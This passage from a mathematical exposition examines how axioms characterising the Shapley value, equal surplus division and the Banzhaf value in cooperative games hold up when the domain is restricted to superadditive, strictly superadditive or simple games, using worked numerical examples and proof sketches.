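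The axiom excludes, for example, the following rule. If the grand coalition's dividend and the rest of v(N) are both positive, the rule sets the dividend aside, calculates the Shapley value of the remaining game, and scales the payoffs up to sum to v(N). Otherwise, it uses the ordinary Shapley value. Suppose v(1) = v(2) = 1, v(3) = −1, v(12) = v(123) = 3 and v(13) = v(23) = 0. The rule gives (2¼, 2¼, −1½). If players 1 and 2 report that they can earn only 2 as a pair, they get 3 each. Both games are superadditive, so restricting the domain to superadditive games does not prevent this manipulation.

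Basteck and Huettner's main theorem states that, for both superadditive and unrestricted games, only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, equal treatment, the null player axiom, reallocation-proofness and weak coalitional monotonicity, except with two players. However, the axioms do not determine the payoffs in games where v(N) = 0, so the theorem as stated has an exception on both domains.

One rule doubles every player's Shapley value if v(N) = 0 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The rule is efficient, because doubled payoffs that add up to 0 still add up to 0, and null players still get nothing. A reallocation within a group does not change v(N), so the rule is also reallocation-proof. Weak coalitional monotonicity compares games with different v(N) only when M = N, and in that case efficiency guarantees that the axiom holds. Yet if three players always contribute 1, −1 and 0, this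 rule gives them 2, −2 and 0. Games with v(N) = 0 are not unusual, since they include all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's zero-sum games.

The exception disappears under a stronger axiom, coalitional monotonicity, which requires that if v(M) rises and nothing else changes, no member of M gets less. Basteck and Huettner mention it as a possible replacement for the weak version. If v(N) = 0 and we raise it by a small ε > 0, the theorem gives every player his original Shapley value plus ε/n. By coalitional monotonicity, his original payoff cannot have been higher than that. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, nobody originally got more than his Shapley value. The original payoffs and the Shapley values both add up to 0, so they must be equal. Raising v(N) preserves superadditivity, so the argument holds on both domains.

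With two players, the axioms still do not determine a unique rule. Every efficient rule is reallocation-proof in this case, and Basteck and Huettner give a rule other than the Shapley value that satisfies all the axioms. On superadditive games, their rule gives the whole surplus to the player who earns more alone, or splits v(N) equally if both earn the same. If v(1) = 10, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 12, it gives (12, 0), while the Shapley value gives (11, 1).

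Nor does the theorem hold on strictly superadditive games. Without null players, equal division satisfies all the axioms, whereas Young's marginality excludes it.

### Keeping the proof inside the domain

The proof begins with additive games, in which each player i always contributes x_i. Constrained marginality and equal treatment imply that, once v(N) is fixed, a player's payoff depends only on his own x_i. If two players shift worth between themselves, the others' payoffs stay the same, so the two players' total payoff does too. With at least three players, the payoff must then be a linear function of x_i, once weak coalitional monotonicity rules out some irregular functions.

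A null player has x_i = 0 and gets 0. If all players contribute the same, each has x_i = v(N)/n and gets v(N)/n. These two points determine the line, so everyone gets x_i. If v(N) = 0, the two points are the same and the slope is not determined, which explains the exception.

Next, add λu_N with λ > 0, so that the grand coalition earns λ more. Player i must still get at least x_i. He would get exactly x_i if the others could earn the λ without him, and they cannot gain by losing that ability. This holds for every value of x_i, so his payoff must still rise one for one with x_i. Each player i therefore gets x_i + λ/n.

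An induction on the number of non-zero dividends covers the other games. If a coalition T without player i has dividend d, we can remove d·u_T and add d/|T| to each T member's contribution to every coalition they join. Player i's contributions and v(N) stay the same, so his payoff does too. This leaves only the payoffs of players who belong to every coalition with a non-zero dividend. Changing the individual worths while keeping v(N) fixed makes these players interchangeable, and efficiency then determines their payoffs.

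Removing a positive dividend from a superadditive game can produce a game that is not superadditive. Suppose we remove u_12 from the majority game, u_12 + u_13 + u_23 − 2u_123, and give ½ each to players 1 and 2. Players 1 and 3 together then earn 3/2 and player 2 alone earns ½, a total of 2, but all three together earn only 1.

Basteck and Huettner therefore use two inductions. The first covers only games in which every coalition of two or more players has a non-negative dividend. These games stay superadditive when a dividend is removed.

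The second induction uses the fact that any superadditive game can be written as v* + x − ṽ, where x is additive and all players are interchangeable in v*. Both v* and ṽ have non-negative dividends, with zero dividends for single players. The first induction covers v* + x, so the second only has to remove the terms of ṽ one at a time. Removing d·u_T from ṽ adds d·u_T to the whole game. To keep v(N) the same, d/|T| is then subtracted from each coalition's worth for every member of T it contains. Neither change can break superadditivity.

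The case where the only term left in ṽ is λu_N needs an extra argument, which Basteck and Huettner do not give, because no player is outside that term's coalition. By constrained marginality, player i's payoff stays the same if we lower the worths of the smaller coalitions without him while keeping his contributions and v(N) unchanged. We do this until the worth of N∖{i} can fall by λ without breaking superadditivity. By weak coalitional monotonicity, that fall does not reduce player i's payoff. After it, his contributions are the same as in v* plus an additive game, where his payoff is x_i plus a constant. Before the fall, his payoff is therefore at most x_i plus a constant, for every value of x_i, so it must again rise one for one with x_i. Efficiency then gives every player his Shapley value.

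### Weak monotonicity and mixtures with equal division

A further axiom, weak monotonicity, lies between strong monotonicity and constrained marginality. If neither v(N) nor any of a player's contributions falls, his payoff must not fall. Casajus and Huettner (2014), in *Weakly monotonic solutions for cooperative games*, proved that on the domain of all games the only rules that satisfy it along with efficiency and equal treatment are

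α·Sh + (1 − α)·ED, with α between 0 and 1.

Again, the result holds only if the number of players is not two. Adding the null player axiom leaves only the Shapley value. *Combining the Shapley value and the equal division solution* (Van den Brink and Funaki, 2025) surveys these mixtures and the bargaining procedures that lead to them, which differ in whether negotiations can break down.

The upper limit on α comes from changes in v(N). The rule 2·Sh − ED satisfies reallocation-proofness and weak coalitional monotonicity, but it can lower a player's payoff when the other players become more productive and his own contributions stay the same. Weak monotonicity forbids this. It also excludes equal surplus division on both domains, because that rule gives player 3 different payoffs in u_1 and u_12 even though he is null and v(N) is 1 in both, as shown in the previous section.

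Combining Young's decomposition with the steps above gives a proof for superadditive games with three or more players. In 2023, Basteck and Huettner wrote that it was not clear how to adapt Casajus and Huettner's proof to these games.

1. Let s be any superadditive game in which all players are interchangeable, and let each player i add a further x_i to every coalition he joins. For fixed s and v(N), a player's payoff is a linear function of x_i, by the same argument as for additive games. Weak monotonicity makes its slope α non-negative and rules out irregular functions.
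2. The slope is the same for every s and every v(N). Take two such games, with v(N) at least as large in the first. If a player's x_i is larger in the first game by a big enough fixed amount, all his contributions are larger there too, so he must get at least as much. This has to hold however large or small x_i is, which is impossible for two lines with different slopes.
3. By efficiency, the payoffs in these games are α·Sh + (1 − α)·ED. If v(N) rises by 1 only because the others' individual worths rise, player i's payoff changes by (1 − α)/n. Weak monotonicity requires this to be non-negative, so α is at most 1.
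4. Any other superadditive game is such a game minus non-negative multiples of unanimity games, as in Young's proof. Remove these terms one at a time, adjusting the individual worths to keep v(N) fixed. The grand coalition is never among them, because it is the only coalition of its size and its dividend is already in s. Some player is therefore always outside a subtracted coalition, and the induction goes through.

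Every game in this argument is superadditive if the original game is, so Casajus and Huettner's theorem also holds on the superadditive domain. The argument also works for strictly superadditive games, where null player axioms cannot narrow the mixtures to the Shapley value.

### Monotonicity in a player's own worth

*Deriving Egalitarian and Proportional Principles from Individual Monotonicity* (Funaki and Koriyama, 2025) proves a monotonicity theorem for equal surplus division. Its axiom says that if two games have the same surplus, v(N) − Σ_j v({j}), and player i's own worth, v({i}), is at least as high in the first game as in the second, then his payoff must also be at least as high in the first. Equal surplus division is the only rule that satisfies this axiom, efficiency and equal treatment, whether the domain is all games or only superadditive ones.

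For example, let v(1) = 10, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 12, so the surplus is 2. Lowering both v(1) and v(12) by 10 changes neither the surplus nor player 2's own worth, so his payoff is the same in both games. The players are interchangeable in the new game and get 1 each, so player 2 also gets 1 in the original game and player 1 gets 11.

With more players, one lowers the individual worths to zero one at a time and reduces v(N) by the same amounts. Funaki and Koriyama set the worth of every coalition larger than a single player but smaller than N to the sum of its members' individual worths. The resulting games are superadditive because v(N) is never less than the sum of all the individual worths. They are also convex, so the theorem holds on the convex domain too.

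A small change extends the proof to strictly superadditive games, where the characterisations of equal surplus division in the previous section all fail. A coalition of k players now earns the sum of its members' worths plus a share (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the surplus, instead of the whole surplus going to the grand coalition. Merging two coalitions then adds 1/(n − 1) of the surplus, which is positive in a strictly superadditive game.

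Funaki and Koriyama also consider games in which the individual worths have a positive sum. If the axiom compares games with the same ratio of v(N) to this sum, instead of the same surplus, the only remaining rule divides v(N) in proportion to the individual worths. This theorem also holds on the superadditive domain.

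## What happens to axioms about players who leave or merge?

The axioms so far compare games with the same players. Other axioms compare a game with the smaller game that results when some players leave or two merge. On the superadditive domain, such an axiom can apply only if the smaller game is also superadditive, which depends on how the players leave.

### Leaving with nothing

The simplest way to remove player j is to delete him and keep the worths of all coalitions that do not contain him. The remaining game, written v∖j, is superadditive if v is, because its coalitions have the same worths as in v. Deletion preserves strict superadditivity for the same reason.

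Myerson's balanced contributions axiom requires any two players to lose equally from each other's departure:

f_i(v) − f_i(v∖j) = f_j(v) − f_j(v∖i).

Players may threaten to stop cooperating unless others meet their demands. Under this axiom, any two players can hurt each other by the same amount by stopping.

The Shapley value satisfies the balanced contributions axiom because deleting player j removes exactly the dividends of the coalitions that contain j. Player i therefore loses the sum of d_T/|T| over all coalitions T that contain both players, where d_T is the dividend of T, and j loses the same amount if i leaves. Induction on the number of players shows that no other efficient rule satisfies the axiom.

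1. In a one-player game, efficiency determines the payoff.
2. Suppose the axioms determine the payoffs in all games with fewer than n players. In an n-player game, f_i(v) − f_j(v) must equal f_i(v∖j) − f_j(v∖i), which we already know.
3. This gives the difference between any two players' payoffs. Since the payoffs add up to v(N), it also gives the payoffs themselves.

Player 1, who owns the only left glove in the three-trader glove market, gets ½ if player 2 leaves, and player 2 gets 0 if player 1 leaves. Player 1 must therefore get ½ more than player 2 in the full game. Players 2 and 3 must get the same amount, and the payoffs add up to 1, so they are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

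The induction works on any domain that contains v∖j whenever it contains v, such as those of all games, superadditive games and strictly superadditive games. It does not work on the cohesive domain. In the earlier game where player 3 coordinates two others, deleting him leaves a pair that earns 1 together but 2 apart. This smaller game is not cohesive, so the axiom does not constrain player 3's payoff relative to the others'. The Shapley value and the superadditive Shapley value differ in the original game, yet both satisfy efficiency and balanced contributions on the cohesive domain.

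Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, express the same idea with a single number for each game, called its potential. The potential is 0 when there are no players, and each player's payoff is the amount by which the potential falls if he leaves. Efficiency then determines each game's potential from the potentials of its subgames. In the glove market, the pairs 12 and 13 have potential ½ and the pair 23 has potential 0. The three payoffs must sum to 1, so the potential P of the full game satisfies 3P − ½ − ½ − 0 = 1, which gives P = 2/3. Player 1 gets 2/3 − 0 = 2/3 and the others get 2/3 − ½ = 1/6 each, which are again the Shapley payoffs.

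Myerson also allows unequal weights, so that λ_i times player i's loss equals λ_j times player j's. For any positive weights, exactly one efficient rule satisfies this condition. In the two-player game with v(1) = 10, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 12, weights of 1 and 2 split the surplus of 2 into 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2.

### Leaving with a payment

Suppose instead that the players agree on a division, and then player k takes his payoff x_k and leaves. The others divide what remains in a new game, called the reduced game. A rule is consistent if it gives those players the same payoffs in the reduced game as in the original one.

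All the remaining players together have v(N) − x_k to divide. The worth of a smaller coalition S depends on how far it can still use player k's help. Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, compares several definitions, including these three:

- Davis–Maschler: S earns the larger of v(S) and v(S ∪ {k}) − x_k, so it can hire player k for x_k if that pays.
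- Hart–Mas-Colell: S earns v(S ∪ {k}) minus what the rule would pay player k if only he and S were present.
- Sobolev: S earns a weighted average of v(S ∪ {k}) − x_k and v(S), with weight |S|/(n − 1) on the first.

The table shows what happens when player 3 leaves with his Shapley value, which is ⅓ in the majority game and 1/6 in the glove market. The last column shows each remaining player's own worth plus half the surplus.

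| Original game | Reduced game | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Superadditive | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Davis–Maschler | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | no | (⅓, ⅓) |
| Majority | Hart–Mas-Colell | ½ | ½ | 2/3 | no | (⅓, ⅓) |
| Majority | Sobolev | ⅓ | ⅓ | 2/3 | yes | (⅓, ⅓) |
| Glove market | Davis–Maschler | 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 | yes | (5/6, 0) |
| Glove market | Hart–Mas-Colell | ½ | 0 | 5/6 | yes | (2/3, 1/6) |
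| Glove market | Sobolev | 5/12 | −1/12 | 5/6 | yes | (2/3, 1/6) |

The first two reduced games of the majority game are not superadditive because the worths of players 1 and 2 each include player 3's help, although he cannot help both at once. The Shapley payoffs of ⅓ would still be consistent. But a rule defined only on superadditive games assigns no payoffs in these reduced games, so we cannot check whether it is consistent there.

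Hart and Mas-Colell proved that, on the domain of all games, the Shapley value is the only efficient rule that is consistent with their reduced game and splits the surplus equally in two-player games. The proof is close to the one for balanced contributions. If everyone except i and j leaves, the reduced game assigns f_i(v∖j) to i alone, f_j(v∖i) to j alone, and f_i(v) + f_j(v) to the pair. Splitting the surplus equally is then equivalent to balanced contributions. Under the Shapley value, this reduced game is superadditive only if neither player would gain from the other's departure. In the majority game both would gain, since a player's payoff rises from ⅓ to ½ when another player leaves.

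The Shapley value violates Davis–Maschler consistency in the glove market, even though the reduced game is superadditive. Driessen reports Sobolev's theorem that, on the domain of all games, the prenucleolus is the only rule that satisfies this kind of consistency and two standard invariance axioms. The prenucleolus is the version of the nucleolus that does not impose individual rationality.

### Keeping the reduced game in the domain

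Most of these theorems avoid the problem by admitting all games. Another approach requires consistency only for reduced games with one or two players. Dietzenbacher and Sudhölter (2020), in *Hart-Mas-Colell consistency and the core in convex games*, explain that this works on the convex domain. The Hart–Mas-Colell reduced game of a convex game may not be convex if it has three or more players, but it always is with two, because no player's Shapley value in a convex game rises when someone else leaves. This approach does not help on the superadditive domain, since even the two-player reduced games of the majority game are not superadditive.

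One can also require consistency only when the reduced game is superadditive. With only three possible players, this weaker axiom allows rules other than the Shapley value. Suppose single players earn 0, v(12) = 10, v(13) = 9, v(23) = 8 and v(123) = 10. If player 3 leaves, the Hart–Mas-Colell worths of players 1 and 2 are 4.5 and 4, so the reduced game is not superadditive if player 3 took more than 1.5. The same is true if player 2 leaves with more than 1, or player 1 with more than 0.5. Dividing the 10 equally gives each player more than these amounts, so a rule could do that here and use the Shapley value in all other games. The Shapley value in this game is about (3.83, 3.33, 2.83).

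With an unlimited supply of players, the weakened axiom singles out the Shapley value if we also require individual rationality. Suppose we add a new player to any game and give a large dividend to each coalition that lacks just one of the original players, and a much larger one to the new grand coalition. Individual rationality then ensures that no pair would gain from each other's departure. Consistency therefore applies to every pair, and the resulting equations determine the payoffs in the original game as well.

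Sobolev's reduced game needs no such restriction, because it is superadditive whenever the original game is. We can think of the weight |S|/(n − 1) as the share of the time that player k works with S. If S and T merge, k works with them for the sum of their two shares. They could still work separately, with k joining S for its share of the time and T for its share. Superadditivity of v ensures that they earn at least as much at every moment by working together.

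Driessen states Sobolev's theorem about the Shapley value for all games, but it also holds on the superadditive domain. Suppose an efficient rule is consistent in Sobolev's sense, splits the surplus equally in two-player games and equals the Shapley value in all games with fewer than n players. If it gives player k an amount g more than his Shapley value in an n-player game, the other players have g less to share in the reduced game, so each must get g/(n − 1) less than his Shapley value. The same reasoning applies when any other player leaves, so g must be 0 if there are three or more players.

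The usual reduced game for the core is Davis and Maschler's. According to Dietzenbacher and Sudhölter, one characterisation of the core based on this reduced game also holds on superadditive games. The majority game causes no difficulty for this characterisation because its core is empty, so player 3 cannot leave with a core division. If the original division is in the core, no coalition in the reduced game earns more than its members receive in that division, so every two-player reduced game is superadditive.

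### Merging and the Banzhaf value

If player j merges into player i, then i brings j to every coalition i joins. A coalition S that contains i now earns v(S ∪ {j}), and one without i still earns v(S). Disjoint coalitions in the merged game correspond to disjoint coalitions in the original, so merging preserves superadditivity and strict superadditivity.

Under the Shapley value, players can gain or lose by merging. In the majority game, players 1 and 2 get 2/3 in total, but after merging they control every decision and get 1. In u_123 they also get 2/3 in total, but only 1/2 after merging.

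The Banzhaf value, introduced for voting games in 1965, avoids these effects. It is the unweighted average of a player's marginal contributions to all coalitions of the other players:

Ba_i(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ_{S⊆N∖{i}} [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

In the unanimity game u_T, each member of T gets 1/2^(|T|−1). If two members merge, T has one member fewer and each share doubles, so the merged player gets what the two received before. Since the Banzhaf value is additive, the same is true in every game. This property is called 2-efficiency:

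f_i(merged game) = f_i(v) + f_j(v).

Despite its name, 2-efficiency does not imply efficiency. The Banzhaf value gives each player ½ in the majority game, for a total of 3/2, and ¼ in u_123, for a total of 3/4. Like the Shapley value, it satisfies balanced contributions, and the two differ only in the total they allocate. Béal and colleagues note that balanced contributions determines a unique rule once the total is specified.

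Casajus (2010) proved in *Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value* that the Banzhaf value is the only rule that satisfies 2-efficiency and the dummy player axiom, which gives each dummy player its own worth. The theorem holds on all games, on superadditive games and on superadditive simple games, but not on all simple games. The working paper's formal results show that it holds on superadditive games, although the introduction wrongly names that domain as the exception.

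For a two-player superadditive game v with surplus d, a variant of Casajus's proof uses only superadditive games. It starts with a five-player game z in which players 1, 2 and 3 earn d if all three are present, while players 4 and 5 are dummies who always add v(1) and v(2).

1. Merging player 3 into player 1 gives the same game as merging him into player 2. In this game, players 1 and 2 therefore get f_1(z) + f_3(z) and f_2(z) + f_3(z).
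2. If players 1 and 2 now merge too, they become a dummy with worth d. Hence f_1(z) + f_2(z) + 2f_3(z) = d. The same holds with the three players' roles exchanged, so each gets d/4 in z, and players 1 and 2 get d/2 each in the four-player game.
3. In the four-player game, merge player 4 into player 1, who then gets v(1) + d/2. If players 1 and 2 merged as well, they would be a dummy with worth v(1) + d, so player 2 still gets d/2.
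4. Finally, merge player 5 into player 2. The resulting game is v, and player 2 gets v(2) + d/2. Merging both players of v would give one player who earns v(12), so player 1 gets v(1) + d/2.

In a game with three or more players, merging two players gives a smaller game whose payoffs we already know. This determines f_i + f_j, f_i + f_k and f_j + f_k for any three players, and therefore each player's payoff.

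This theorem makes equal treatment and marginality redundant. Andrzej Nowak's theorem, which *Marginality, differential marginality, and the Banzhaf value* (2011) extended to superadditive games, requires both axioms.

### Where the merging theorems fail

On the domain of all simple games, Casajus's counterexample is a rule that pays the Banzhaf value if the grand coalition wins and gives everyone 0 if it loses. Merging players does not change whether the grand coalition wins, so the rule is 2-efficient. If a dummy wins alone, the grand coalition wins too, so the rule also satisfies the dummy player axiom. The rule differs from the Banzhaf value when player 1 wins alone but loses if player 2 joins him. The Banzhaf value is then (½, −½), while Casajus's rule gives (0, 0). The proof above cannot exclude Casajus's rule because d is −1 here, and a coalition in a simple game cannot earn −1. In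 a superadditive simple game, the grand coalition loses only if every coalition loses, so the two rules agree on that domain.

Adding the transfer axiom restores uniqueness on all simple games. The game just described is e_1, so every non-empty coalition wins in e_1 ∨ u_2, and none wins in e_1 ∧ u_2. The reasoning in steps 1 and 2 gives payoffs of (½, ½) when every non-empty coalition wins. Transfer therefore requires payoffs of (½, ½) − (0, 1) = (½, −½) in e_1. Casajus shows that either marginality or differential marginality would also restore uniqueness. Under differential marginality, the difference between two players' payoffs depends only on the differences between their contributions.

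The superadditive domain matters if we weaken 2-efficiency to require only that merging never lower two players' total payoff. Casajus proves that on all games, this weaker axiom, additivity and the dummy player axiom characterise the Banzhaf value. If merging raised the total in a game v, additivity would imply that it lowered the total in −v, so the total must stay the same. This argument fails on the superadditive domain, because −v is usually not superadditive when v is. There, the rule that gives each player i the payoff v({i}) also satisfies all three axioms, because v({i, j}) is at least v({i}) + v({j}). Adding equal treatment or marginality does not exclude this rule, but requiring full 2-efficiency does.

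Casajus proves a similar theorem for simple games, with transfer in place of additivity, and states that it also holds on superadditive simple games. The second claim is incorrect, because assigning each player i the amount v({i}) satisfies the axioms there too. The proof uses the game u_1 ∨ u_2, which is not superadditive because players 1 and 2 can each win alone.

On the strictly superadditive domain, the dummy player axiom applies only to one-player games. Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, mention a rule that gives every player v(N)/2ⁿ⁻¹. This rule is 2-efficient both on the domain of all games and on the strictly superadditive domain, but it satisfies the dummy player axiom only on the latter. An earlier theorem by Ehud Lehrer still holds on the strictly superadditive domain, since it replaces the dummy player axiom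 with an equal split of the surplus in two-player games.

Casajus and Takeng also combine merging with deletion in one axiom. It requires that when two players merge and the merged player leaves, a third player's payoff changes by the sum of the changes that each original player's departure alone would cause. In u_123, player 3 loses ¼ under the Banzhaf value if either player 1 or player 2 leaves, and ½ if they merge and then leave. Under the Shapley value, player 3 loses ⅓ if either leaves, but ½ rather than the required ⅔ if they merge and then leave. Together with the usual payoffs in one- and two-player games, this axiom characterises the Banzhaf value on both the unrestricted and superadditive domains, because merging or deleting players in a game from either domain gives another game in that domain.

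The table shows where each list of axioms characterises the Banzhaf value.

| Axioms | All games | Superadditive | Strictly superadditive | All simple | Superadditive simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-efficiency, equal split of two-player surplus | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2-efficiency, dummy player | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Merging never hurts, dummy player, additivity (transfer for simple games) | yes | no | no | yes | no |
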